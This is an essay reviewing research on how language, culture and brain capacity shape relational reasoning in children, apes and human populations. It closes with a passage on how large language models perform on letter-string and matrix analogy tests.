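Without help, only the four-year-olds scored above chance. In the word training, children taught a puppet to say "same" or "different" about pairs of pictures. This seems to have helped three-year-olds, though their lead over untrained three-year-olds narrowly missed statistical significance. Those who learned the words quickly scored 83% on the later test, compared with 57% for the slower ones. This gap could mean that the words help, or that children who already grasp sameness find both the training and the test easy. Nearly half of the two-year-olds never mastered the words.

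In the last column, the experimenter called the sample a "truffet" and asked which of the other cards was also a truffet. Christie and Gentner think the word prompted children to compare the cards and so discover the relation. Kroupin and Carey (2022), in *You cannot find what you are not looking for*, suggest instead that children may have attached the word to a sense of sameness they already had. Children could then pick the "truffet" on each trial without looking at the sample, because a "same" pair was always the right answer.

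Gentner's group has since closed that loophole for four-year-olds. In *The Role of Language in Forming the Concepts Same and Different*, Shivaram, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 79 children without training or feedback. One group saw only "same" samples, one only "different" samples and one a mixture, and all three averaged between 66% and 68% correct. In a second experiment, 31 children averaged 72% over 16 mixed trials. The researchers also asked the children to explain two of their choices. In the second experiment, children who said "same" or "different" in both explanations averaged 98% on the trials, and those who used neither word averaged 58%. In the first experiment, the averages were 79% and 64%, which was not a significant difference.

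The children gave these explanations after choosing, and a child who has solved the puzzle by noticing sameness has more reason to say "same". The correlation therefore can't show that the word made the solution possible. Some children also succeeded without using either word.

The 2026 result conflicts with one from another laboratory. Kroupin and Carey gave 24 four-year-olds eight mixed trials without help and found an average of only 41%. Shivaram and colleagues suggest that their simple, familiar shapes made the relation easier to see than the unusual shapes in the other study. They also excluded ten children in each experiment for failing easy check trials, whereas Kroupin and Carey used no such filter, which could explain part of the gap. The age at which children seem to grasp the relation evidently depends on the cards and the sample of children.

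### Failing because of looking for something else

Kroupin and Carey suspected that four-year-olds can represent sameness but don't expect it to matter in this game. To test this, they gave another 24 children eight trials of a different matching game before the main task. A card with three figures went with another card with three, and a card with one went with another card with one. If a child chose wrongly, the experimenter explained the rule. Nobody mentioned sameness or difference, and no trial required matching one "same" pair to another.

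These children then averaged 64% on the relational task, without feedback. Seven of the 24 got at least seven of the eight trials right, compared with one in the untrained group. A child who guesses has a 3.5% chance of doing that, so about one in 24 would do so by luck. Training on size also helped, but training on matching identical objects did not. The number training probably stopped some children from searching for similar shapes, since eight trials about number could hardly have taught them what sameness is. But most of the trained children got fewer than seven trials right, so the experiment supports this explanation for some four-year-olds and leaves it open for the rest.

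Adults know what "same" means, but when they could match a "same" pair either with another "same" pair or with a card that shared one of its shapes, they chose the other "same" pair only about half the time. The same training, on number and size, raised that share. An earlier study, Kroupin and Carey's *Why Would 'Same' Go With 'Same'?*, found that explicit instructions were enough for even three-year-olds to succeed. Christie and Gentner's practice trials, in which the experimenter said which card matched without saying why, had not helped children of that age.

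A word can also draw attention to a relation without naming it. Zhu (2025), in *Preschoolers Represent Abstract Relations Predicated on Kind Membership*, used cards with pictures of animals. A card with two different-looking cats matched a card with two different-looking frogs. Four-year-olds scored 52%. After training in which they heard the animals' names, four-year-olds scored 76% and five-year-olds 82%, while three-year-olds stayed at chance. With unfamiliar kinds, made-up nouns helped four- and five-year-olds, but made-up adjectives didn't. Although "cat" doesn't mean "same", hearing it twice directs a child's attention to the kind of animal rather than its appearance.

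What children look for also varies between countries. *Context shapes early diversity in abstract thought*, a 2019 study by Alexandra Carstensen and her colleagues, compared children in the United States and China using a box that plays music. Some children saw it play for two pairs of identical blocks but not for two mismatched pairs, while others saw the reverse. Each child then chose between a new identical pair and a new mismatched pair to make the box play. American children did well as toddlers, worse at around three and better again later, while Chinese children did well throughout. The researchers think American three-year-olds have learned to expect that individual objects matter, perhaps because they are learning so many nouns. A missing concept can't explain the drop at three, because toddlers pass the same task.

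The toddlers' success does not show that they compared one relation with another because, as Kroupin and Carey point out, a child can pass by learning the rule "choose the identical pair".

*Relational Reasoning Across Cultures* (Carstensen, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) added South Korea to the comparison of American and Chinese children. Korean parents' speech is rich in verbs, but their children's vocabularies lean towards nouns by about 30 months. Of 41 toddlers who had to find the identical pair, 28 chose correctly, but only 25 of the 50 who had to find the mismatched pair did. By the age of three, Korean children leaned neither towards objects, as American children do, nor towards relations, as Chinese children do, but their performance was closer to the Americans'. So a bias towards objects is probably not the only reason three-year-olds struggle with relational reasoning.

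These findings fit the broader claim that culture shapes human reasoning. They also suggest that children may learn from their culture habits of noticing some relations and ignoring others, as well as relations they could not have found alone.

### People who lack the words

Training studies can only speed up what nearly all children eventually learn. To find out what happens without the words, researchers have studied deaf people who grew up with no usable language because they couldn't hear speech and nobody around them signed. These people invent gestures called homesigns. In 2013, Gentner, Özyürek, Gürcanli and Goldin-Meadow reported on deaf children in Istanbul whose homesigns did not express spatial relations. On a spatial mapping task like the one with the boxes, these children did worse than hearing children matched to them on another cognitive test. The matching makes a general delay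 a less likely explanation, but children without a language also miss many conversations and explanations, which might account for some of the difference.

A closer comparison comes from Nicaragua, where deaf pupils who came together in new schools from the late 1970s created a sign language that later pupils enriched. In 2010 Jennie Pyers and colleagues compared adults from the first two waves of pupils. The second wave had more consistent signs for spatial relations, such as left and right. Its members were also better at finding hidden objects after the researchers had disoriented them or rotated the hiding place, although they were younger and had signed for fewer years. Both groups had a language and a community, so the richness of the spatial vocabulary is a plausible cause of the difference.

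Number words are the clearest example of how a word can ease memory. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues tested four Nicaraguan adults who used homesigns and lived among people who count and handle money. The four could communicate about quantities, but for sets of more than three they often held up the wrong number of fingers, and they didn't always match one set to another correctly. Living in a culture that uses numbers had not been enough for them to represent larger numbers exactly without a list of number words.

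The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Michael Frank and colleagues found in 2008 that Pirahã adults could lay out as many objects as the researchers had, even with larger sets, as long as everything stayed in view. They made errors when they had to remember the quantity. Frank's group concluded that number words help people keep track of exact quantities across time and place, but don't create the idea of an exact match. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora cast some doubt on this in 2012, when people in another Pirahã village made errors even with the objects in view.

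Relational words may save memory in a similar way. To compare two pairs shape by shape, a child has to keep four shapes in mind. If she thinks "same" and "same", she has only two things to remember. So when a word improves performance in an experiment, that alone doesn't show whether the word saved memory or helped the child learn a new relation. A better design would keep the relation constant and vary how much the child has to remember, as Frank's group did with number.

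### Apes with and without symbols

Researchers can compare apes that have learned symbols with apes of the same species that haven't. According to Shivaram and colleagues, three of Premack's chimpanzees learned a system of physical symbols that included "same" and "different", and all three passed the relational matching task, while two without such training failed. Thompson, Oden and Boysen repeated the comparison in 1997 with four chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" and one that hadn't. Christie and Gentner report that the researchers rewarded every choice, right or wrong, so the animals couldn't learn the answers during the test. All four trained animals reached 75% correct, in as few as 32 trials, while the fifth failed after well over a hundred.

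These results are striking, but they come from very few animals. If three of Premack's five chimpanzees would have passed regardless of training, the chance that those three were the ones trained with symbols is one in ten. The corresponding chance for the later study is one in five. The symbol-trained animals had also spent far more time solving problems with people.

Sarah Boysen and her colleagues avoided this difficulty by testing the same chimpanzees with and without symbols. A chimpanzee pointed to one of two piles of sweets and received the other, so it could get more sweets by pointing to the smaller pile. The chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger pile, even after many trials. But when Arabic numerals they had already learned replaced the sweets, they chose the smaller number and got the larger reward. They failed again when the real sweets returned. The numerals removed the sight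 of the food without adding any information about quantity.

Chimpanzees may have some sense of sameness before any training. After handling several pairs of identical objects, infant chimpanzees show more interest in a pair that doesn't match, while infant macaques do not. Gentner uses this finding to answer the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that nobody can learn a word without already being able to represent what it means. She suggests that the infant chimpanzee registers sameness only implicitly, and that a symbol for sameness lets the animal use it in a new task. She admits that this is only a partial answer.

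Training with symbols is not enough for every species to learn to match relations. Macaques trained on tokens for "same" and "different" learned to match objects but not relations. Later studies are evidence against Gentner's 2003 view that symbols are at least necessary. Six of 28 baboons learned to match relations without symbols, after between 15,400 and 32,100 trials. Crows and parrots also did so, after training on colour, identity, number and size. Crows averaged 83% on the relational trials and parrots 72%. However, the birds also had practice trials in which the relational match was identical to the sample, which may have helped them find the right rule.

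### Whether apes lack the machinery

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), the best-known opposing account, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argue that other animals can't form the kind of relational representations people have, however much they learn. Kroupin and Carey (2021), in *Population differences in performance on Relational Match to Sample*, quote their two requirements for such representations. A representation of "same" has to be "independent of any particular source of stimulus control", so that it applies to sounds or ideas as readily as to shapes. It must also be systematically available for further reasoning. On this account, language could be as much a product of the human ability to form these representations as a cause of it.

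Gentner and Christie (2008), in *Relational language supports relational cognition in humans and apes*, agree with them that human superiority comes from relational ability, but disagree about how much of that ability must come from language. In their review, Kroupin and Carey go further and conclude that successful training rules out an absolute lack of capacity in chimpanzees, baboons, crows and parrots.

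That conclusion holds only if the animals compared relations, but they might have matched cards by how varied they looked. One measure of variety is entropy, which is 0 for any set of identical items and log₂ *n* for *n* items that all differ, so it is 1 for a pair of different shapes and 4 for 16. Pigeons and three- and four-year-old children fail with pairs but succeed with sets of 16, which suggests that they can respond to large differences in variety. Shivaram and colleagues argue that no child could learn to use the small difference between 0 and 1 in eight trials without feedback. They add that researchers disagree about whether thousands of trials, which the baboons had, could teach it. The entropy explanation fits Thompson's chimpanzees less well, because they reached the criterion within dozens of unguided trials.

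Even a genuine success with pairs would meet only part of what Penn and his colleagues require. "Same" is about the simplest relation, and a chimpanzee that can match AA to BB might still be unable to learn "uncle", let alone use it to work out who is a cousin. One reviewer of the 2026 manuscript complained that the field keeps using same and different as a stand-in for all relational development. Gentner herself notes that children regularly invent new relational words, and that the tendency to invent symbols sharply separates humans from other apes. If that tendency depends on something in the human brain, passing on existing symbols would not supply it.

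The experiments therefore support a weaker premise than the cultural-knowledge argument needs. A symbol can bring out abilities that a learner doesn't show unaided, and some failures that look like a lack of capacity come from a lack of knowledge or the wrong expectations. But no experiment has given an ape anything like a child's stock of relational words and found that it then reasons like a child.

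## Brains or accumulated knowledge: comparisons of species and populations

One project gave a bonobo a language upbringing close to a child's. From the age of three months, a human child and a bonobo learned to use a keyboard of symbols and to understand spoken English. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 morphemes (the smallest units of meaning) to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood more than it produced. It could tell a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water, but it had trouble with requests to hand over two things at once.

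Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, use this comparison to argue that humans differ from other primates mainly in brain capacity. They attribute the bonobo's difficulty to keeping several items in mind at once rather than to grammar, since it used word order correctly. One ape and one child can't establish this, but few other comparisons give both species similar training in language, and a large difference remained in this one.

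### What more capacity could explain

Most theories of human uniqueness attribute it to one special adaptation, such as imitation, grammar, relational reasoning or theory of mind (the ability to work out what others know and want). Cantlon and Piantadosi call these "silver bullet" hypotheses. They propose instead that evolution increased the rate at which the human brain can store information and pass it between its systems.

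Their main objection to the narrower theories is that other primates also do worse than humans on tasks that need none of the supposed special abilities. In the oddity problem, the subject has to tip over whichever of three wooden objects differs from the other two. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to get 90% right and monkeys needed 3,508. Children aged three to five needed 203 on average, and six-year-olds 96. So if an experiment finds that apes are worse than children at imitation, slower learning in general might explain the result. Monkeys also forget about three times as fast as people on one task, and pigeons about three times as fast as monkeys.

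To explain how a modest increase in capacity could matter so much, Cantlon and Piantadosi consider the sequence ABAB. A learner that can remember only AB, or only ABA, has no evidence that anything repeats, so it needs a memory for four items to notice the pattern. They made this more precise with a computer model that looks for the shortest program that would produce a sequence. The instruction "write AB *n* times" is about as long for *n* = 2 as for *n* = 50, so it saves space only if the sequence is long enough. For sequences of fewer than four or five items, generally no program was shorter than the sequence itself. Even an ideal learner with so small a memory would memorise what it saw and never generalise. Analogies also need at least four terms, as in "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar".

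However, chimpanzees can remember more than four items. In one experiment, numerals flashed on a screen for less than a second, and the chimpanzees then had to touch their locations in order. After a year of practice, they did about as well as people when there were five numerals. With six, they scored 65% and people scored 80%. The relevant limit must therefore concern something harder than storing positions, perhaps keeping track of four items and the relations among them. It is also unclear when children pass this limit. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest between the ages of three and five, but a developmental scheme they cite places the ability to handle relations among four terms at age eleven.

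They also appeal to theorems about computers. A machine whose memory is very small relative to its input can recognise only a simple class of patterns called regular languages. It can't check, for example, that a string contains some number of As followed by the same number of Bs, because that requires counting. Counting to *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits of memory, or 10 bits for a thousand As and 20 for a million. Giving a machine more memory lets it solve more problems, while many other changes to its design don't. But these theorems are about memory that grows with the length of the input. Every brain has a fixed limit, so strictly speaking both humans and chimpanzees can recognise only regular languages. The theorems don't show how much a larger finite memory would help with sequences as short as sentences.

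The human scores also reflect culture. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that instruction speeds up learning, that adults may use words to remember sequences, and that symbols increase the capacity available for a task. A four-year-old who attempts the oddity problem has already had four years of conversation. Tests without words reduce this influence but may not remove it. On one such test, repeating a series of tapped positions, people do better than chance with up to six positions and baboons only with three or four. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that an ape can do whatever a child can until the child is about three. They attribute the later divergence to growing capacity, but by that age children can also talk and take in much of what adults tell them.

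### Brain size and neurons

The human brain is roughly three times the size of a great ape's, according to *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), and 3.5 times the size of a chimpanzee's, according to *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016). The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, including about 16 billion in the cortex. A chimpanzee's brain probably has about a third as many in total.

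Cantlon and Piantadosi report that, across species, the number of neurons in the cortex predicts how well animals resist an impulsive response and how precisely they judge quantities. Crows and their relatives have small brains, but their neurons are packed about as densely as those of primates, and they match monkeys on several tests of rules and relations. Bird and primate brains have different layouts, so this is some evidence that the number of neurons matters more than their exact arrangement. The link between neuron number and ability is only a correlation, though, and other differences between species, such as diet and social life, could explain it.

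The number of neurons an animal has depends on how many progenitor cells the embryo has and how long they keep producing neurons. Production lasts longer in humans than in other primates, so a fairly simple genetic change could have enlarged the whole cortex. Most cortical regions grew, and even the prefrontal cortex, which researchers once thought was different in kind, seems to be mostly a larger version of the chimpanzee's.

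This supports the premise that human and ape brains differ mainly in degree, but someone who thinks compute matters most would also expect a large increase in ordinary neurons.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann and colleagues tested whether humans have more general intelligence than apes or a special talent for learning from their group. If humans simply have more general intelligence, small children should do better than apes at everything. The researchers favoured the second explanation, which they called the cultural intelligence hypothesis. It holds that children are born with social skills that let them absorb a culture and then acquire most other human abilities from it. If that is right, children still too young for school should be better than apes at dealing with people but not at dealing with objects.

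The researchers gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
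| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The overall scores fit the hypothesis well, but results varied across tasks. Children did better than chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about causes and much worse on the fourth, which involved using a stick. Herrmann and colleagues admit that the human specialty might be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. The copying test had only three trials, yet leaving it out would cut the gap in social scores between children and chimpanzees from 38 percentage points to 20.

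Apes' low score for copying may partly reflect preference. Apes can learn from demonstrations but often solve the problem in their own way, while children prefer to do what the demonstrator did. A preference for faithful copying may be as valuable to cumulative culture as the ability to copy, because someone who improvises may lose important details.

Primatologists objected to the way the apes were tested. De Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* that the demonstrator was human for both groups, so only the children were learning from their own species. The children also had a parent beside them and received spoken instructions. Herrmann and colleagues replied that the parents and the instructions should have affected the physical tasks as well, and that the children had been shyer with the experimenters than the apes were. They knew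 of only one study that had compared human and ape demonstrators, and it had found no difference. Their reply reasonably answers most of the objection, but a single study is weak evidence that the demonstrator's species doesn't matter.

Age also complicates the comparison, because the chimpanzees that Herrmann and colleagues tested were ten years old on average. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber and colleagues, 2014) compared children between two and four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, the children were ahead on social tasks but level with the apes on physical ones. By four, they were ahead on physical tasks too, while the apes still performed like two-year-olds. The equality on physical tasks that Herrmann and colleagues found therefore disappears as children grow older.

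The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts this order, since children would first need the social skills with which they learn everything else. But capacity might also explain it. Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that learning from others is especially demanding because the learner has to keep up with another's pace. In an experiment they describe, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one or two steps of a puzzle box from others, but only three- and four-year-old children learned the third. If social tasks require more capacity than physical ones, apes would fall behind on them first. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to measure how much information each task requires.

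### Explorers without local knowledge

Comparing human populations with each other removes the difference in brains. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes how Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 men across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama in 1854 and ignored the advice of the local Cuna people. After their fishhook broke, the men caught no fish. They couldn't make the spears, weirs and canoes that the Cuna used every day, and they poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. Separated groups fired guns to find each other, but the forest muffled the high-pitched shots. The Cuna used drums, because low sounds carry further there. Six men died before a British survey team arrived with Cuna guides and canoes.

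Strain's men had modern brains, frontier experience and the will to survive, but they lacked the knowledge that the Cuna had built up over centuries. Henrich adds that monkeys from another region would probably have done better than the men. That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it.

Other expeditions serve the same purpose in this literature. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* mentions Robert Burke's 1860 attempt to cross Australia, which failed despite advanced equipment and long exposure to the desert. But hunger and illness make such disasters hard to interpret. *Cannibalism*, a medical review, lists lead poisoning from tinned food, botulism and scurvy among the proposed causes of the loss of John Franklin's expedition, which vanished in the Arctic after 1845. Starvation also makes it hard to invent something like a fish trap, and a few months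 is a short time for inventing anything. The famous cases may be unusual too, because failed expeditions make better stories than successful ones.

Even with these reservations, the explorers' case is good evidence that a human brain alone is not enough to live by foraging in an unfamiliar forest. It can't show that a smaller brain would have been enough with the Cuna's knowledge.

### Manioc and copying without understanding

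Henrich also claims that people often benefit from traditions they don't understand. His best-known example is manioc, or cassava, a root crop whose bitter varieties release cyanide. In a passage reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, he describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare it. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid to make a drink and leave the rest for two more days before baking it. The work takes about a quarter of their day.

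Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, so a sensible woman might drop the remaining steps. Her family would develop swollen necks or nerve damage from the leftover cyanide only years later, and hardly anyone could connect those illnesses with a meal that had always tasted fine. Henrich concludes that natural selection favoured people who trusted tradition over their own reasoning.

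Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, agree that culture passes on techniques that one person would struggle to invent, but they doubt that this one requires faith. The laborious early steps obviously affect taste and immediate sickness. When asked about the later steps, Darna Dufour, the anthropologist who had done most of the research on the process, told them that the waiting time ferments the mash, which gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that Tukanoans prefer. Waiting takes time but little effort. A cook may therefore wait because the bread is better, and avoid chronic poisoning without having to trust anyone.

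Mercier and Morin concede that Tukanoans may have learned to like the taste because their bread has always had it. They propose testing this by giving people from other cultures bread made with and without the delay. The forum comment *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures* raises a more speculative objection, that Amazonian peoples may also have evolved a better ability to get rid of cyanide, but offers no data for it.

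Another of Henrich's examples avoids the problem of delayed sickness. Traditional cooks in the Americas add wood ash to maize, which releases niacin and prevents the deficiency disease pellagra. When researchers asked why, people called it their custom and said it wasn't necessary. But the alkali in the ash also loosens the hulls and makes the dough easier to work, so here too an effect that cooks can notice may help sustain the practice.

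The cultural-knowledge argument needs only the point on which both sides agree, that traditions contain more than one person could discover. The dispute matters more for what a machine would have to do with such knowledge. A system that reproduces the recipe has all it needs if blind copying is enough, but if people keep traditions working by tasting, comparing and adjusting, some of the intelligence lies in the people who use the recipe. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* takes a middle position, that many people of modest ability, each inventing a little and choosing among what they see, can produce better designs over the generations than a genius could alone.

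### Tasmania and the size of toolkits

If knowledge depends on a community, a small or isolated community might lose some of it. Henrich made Tasmania the standard example in 2004. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia at least 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, and they had far fewer kinds of tools than mainlanders did. Archaeologists have found bone tools in the older layers but not in those from roughly the last 3,500 years, and fish remains also disappear.

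Henrich explained the losses with a simple model. Everyone in a population of *N* tries to copy its most skilled member. As in the 2018 simulation of brains and culture, the copies fall short on average (here by α) but vary (by β), so a few learners surpass their teacher. The larger the population, the better its luckiest learner is likely to be. From one generation to the next, average skill changes by

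−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill stays level when *N* equals *e* to the power (α/β − 0.577). This critical population is about 620 if α is seven times β, and about 4,550 for a harder skill with α nine times β. A population of 4,000 would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one. These ratios only illustrate the mechanism, since nobody knows the actual values for Tasmanian crafts.

Critics have disputed both the model and the history. The philosopher Krist Vaesen points out that the effect depends on learners finding and copying the most skilled person in the entire population. If children mostly learn from their parents, the size of the island's population makes little difference. The losses in the archaeological record also came thousands of years after the island was isolated. The anthropologist Dwight Read and others have argued that Tasmanians may have given up tools they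 no longer needed because they could get enough food in simpler ways. The claim that Tasmanians had forgotten how to make fire rests on scattered colonial reports, which historians have disputed.

Comparisons of many societies have also given mixed results. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten island societies in Oceania around the time of early European contact. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tools, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Larger populations clearly tended to have more kinds of tools, but the relation was loose. Yap had 43 kinds for fewer than 5,000 people, and the Trobriand Islands had 19 for 8,000. Studies of hunter-gatherers by Mark Collard and his colleagues found that the risk of running out of food predicted how complex toolkits were, but population size did not. Muthukrishna and Henrich nevertheless consider the effect of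 population well established, citing several laboratory experiments and fieldwork.

Nobody in the debate over population size attributes the differing toolkits to differences in brains. People with much the same brain capacity had 13 kinds of fishing tools in one place and 71 in another because of what they had learned, what they needed and whom they could learn from.

### A wheel that improved faster than its makers' understanding

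Laboratory experiments can follow a technology from person to person through a transmission chain, in which each participant starts from what the previous one achieved. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, used a wheel that rolled down a sloping rail. Participants tried to make it go faster by sliding four weights along its spokes.

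Two things affect the wheel's speed, as CNRS, France's national research organisation, explains in its account of the experiment. One is the distance of the weights from the axle. For a balanced wheel of mass *m* and radius *r* that rolls down through a height *h*, the final speed *v* follows from

*v*² = 2*gh* / (1 + *I*/*mr*²),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *I*, the moment of inertia, measures how hard the wheel is to spin. With all the mass at the rim, *I* equals *mr*² and *v*² is *gh*. With nearly all of it at the axle, *I* is close to zero and *v*² is close to 2*gh*, so the wheel ends up about 41% faster. The other factor is balance. If the centre of mass starts high, the wheel accelerates more at first, because the heavy side falls as the wheel begins to turn.

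Derex and colleagues tested understanding separately by showing participants ten pairs of wheels and asking them to predict which wheel in each pair would be faster. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass. Along the chains, the wheels got faster, but the participants' predictions did not improve.

In another version of the experiment, participants also passed on a theory of how the wheel worked, which had no noticeable effect on the rate of improvement. Most theories dealt with only one factor and led later participants to try a narrower range of wheels, so an incorrect or incomplete theory can be worse than none.

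The experiment shows that a group can improve a device by keeping what works, without anyone learning the physics. But the task suited this method well, because participants could see the result within seconds and moving four weights allows far fewer designs than building a boat. Nobody could improve a manioc recipe through such quick trials, because the harm appears only after years. The participants also chose their changes and remembered which had helped, so they were not copying blindly. Someone can have a useful feel for a wheel and still fail a test with ten pictures. The experiment also does not show whether a chimpanzee could take a place in the chain.

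### Whether cultural learning is itself learned

Henrich emphasises cultural learning, but Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, complain that he never explains how it works in the mind. He describes people as biased towards learning from the majority and from those who are older, successful or similar to themselves. Other animals show the same biases. A majority may attract more attention than one individual, and a successful neighbour is often standing closer to the food. Young rats even seek out an adult and eat what it eats, so actively looking for someone to learn from can't be what sets humans apart either.

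Clarke and Heyes are also puzzled by the usual proposals for what sets humans apart. If traditions work best when people follow them without understanding, it is odd to credit their success to working out what an expert believes and intends. Copying body movements doesn't obviously help much with tools, because the learner mainly needs to see how the hammer meets the stone.

They also ask why a blind process should favour good designs. If people can't tell a good hammer from a bad one, good hammers will spread only if something else about them attracts copiers. Learning biases might spread good tools by accident, for instance if respected people tend to own them. The correlation wouldn't have to be perfect, but Henrich would need to show that it exists.

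The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues instead that the skills of cultural learning are "cognitive gadgets" that children build through social interaction. In her account, genes provide only a tolerant temperament, a tendency to pay attention to other people, and unusually powerful general mechanisms for learning, memory and self-control. Children acquire skills such as imitation and mind-reading from their culture, much as they acquire literacy.

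Her main evidence concerns imitation. Earlier studies had suggested that newborns copy gestures, but a study that tested more than 100 infants on 11 gestures at one, three, six and nine weeks of age found no sign of it. In a study of two-year-old twins, genes accounted for 30% of the differences in imitative ability, the environment that twins share for 42%, and their individual experiences for 28%.

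This is good evidence that imitation isn't ready at birth, but weaker evidence against an inherited ability to imitate. Teeth also appear months after birth, without being learned. The twin figures are about why some children imitate better than others, not why children imitate better than chimpanzees. Genes can explain little of the variation in a trait that nearly everyone inherits, such as having two legs.

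If Heyes is right, the cultural and capacity accounts are similar, since her starter kit includes stronger general learning and memory. Cantlon and Piantadosi also say their theory is compatible with versions of the cultural account that include a general increase in ability. But if children acquire even their ways of learning by taking part in social life, a machine that had only the products of culture might lack some of those ways of learning.

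### Why capacity and culture are hard to separate

Evolution seems to have linked brain size to accumulated knowledge. A large brain uses a lot of energy, and Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that our ancestors met this need with richer food, which they obtained through better tools, cooking, and knowledge of where to look for roots and honey. People have to learn all of these, so brains and knowledge could grow together, as they do in the 2018 simulation.

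Culture can also reduce the pressure for biological change. Clarke and Heyes give the example of cheese and yoghurt, which contain less lactose than milk and so made it less of an advantage to digest lactose as an adult. A good notebook might similarly reduce the advantage of a better memory. Whether culture enlarges brains or replaces some of what they do depends on the case.

*Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* describes a separate model in which simulated agents come to rely on others only if their own capacity is intermediate relative to the demands of their environment. The 2018 simulation gave a similar result for skill at individual learning. Humans seem to be an exception, since they are very capable and learn from others constantly. One possible explanation is that they keep making their world more complicated, which would keep their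 capacity intermediate relative to its demands.

How much each factor matters therefore depends on the comparison. The ancestors of people outside Africa began to spread across the world about 60,000 years ago, and by about 12,000 years ago humans lived in most of its major ecosystems. Muthukrishna and Henrich attribute this spread mainly to culture rather than to local genetic adaptation. Writing, algebra and aeroplanes came later, without comparable brain growth. Accumulated knowledge best explains the difference between a forager from that period and an engineer today, while the brain best explains the difference between the child and the bonobo with similar language training.

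What we lack for comparison is a healthy modern human who grew up without any culture. Herrmann and colleagues expect such a person to develop few distinctively human skills. That result would confirm that people need culture to develop human intelligence, but it wouldn't show that an ape could do as well with the same culture. If the person still solved physical problems far better than any ape, that would show that capacity has an effect of its own.

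Raising a child like this would be unethical, and the result would be hard to interpret. Brains develop in response to experience, so a child raised without conversation or teaching would have a different brain as well as less information. A baby also needs carers, who pass on habits and expectations even if they never speak. Finally, a lone child would be the wrong test of what human brains can create, because people build culture together, as the deaf pupils in Nicaragua did with their sign language.

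## Language models as a test of the argument

Nobody can raise a healthy human without culture, but a language model is close to the reverse case. It takes in much of what people have written, yet it has no human brain, body or childhood. If it can reason about relations, text can carry relational knowledge to a learner very unlike the people who wrote it. That would directly support premise 4 of the cultural-knowledge argument, which holds that machines can now absorb this knowledge. It would also give some support to premise 3, that culture transmits it. It would give less support to premise 2, which traces the gap between humans and apes to relational knowledge, because a network with hundreds of billions of parameters might learn from material that a chimpanzee still could not.

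If the argument is right, a model trained on enough text should solve new relational problems, and tools and memory should fix most of its remaining failures. If compute matters most, small models should fail even when trained on the same text, and the failures should shrink as training runs grow. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argued in 2008 that humans have a special capacity for representing relations. On their view, one might expect a network that only predicts text to rely on surface resemblance and fail when the surface changes. Holyoak later helped run the best-known test of this.

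### Analogies with ordinary and scrambled letters

In a letter-string analogy, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. The usual answer is "i j k m". Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such problems to GPT-3 and 57 students. In some, the solver had to apply the rule to words, changing "cold cool warm" to "cold cool hot". They also invented a matrix test, in which the solver fills the empty corner of a three-by-three grid of numbers.

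GPT-3 outscored the average student on both tests, although the best student solved every matrix. Its accuracy also varied across the types of letter problem much as the students' did, with a correlation of 0.7. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the matrix test with Mixtral-8x7B, a model that anyone can download, and confirmed the original effects.

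Most of the letter problems used the normal alphabet, which GPT-3 had met countless times in training. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that it was partly reciting, so they kept the rules and scrambled the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, reproduce an item whose alphabet includes these two stretches:

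… k w b f z t … q a h v g m …

If "q a h v" changes to "q a h m", what should "k w b f" become? In this alphabet, m comes two places after v, so the last letter moves two places along. The letter two places after f is t, so the answer is "k w b t".

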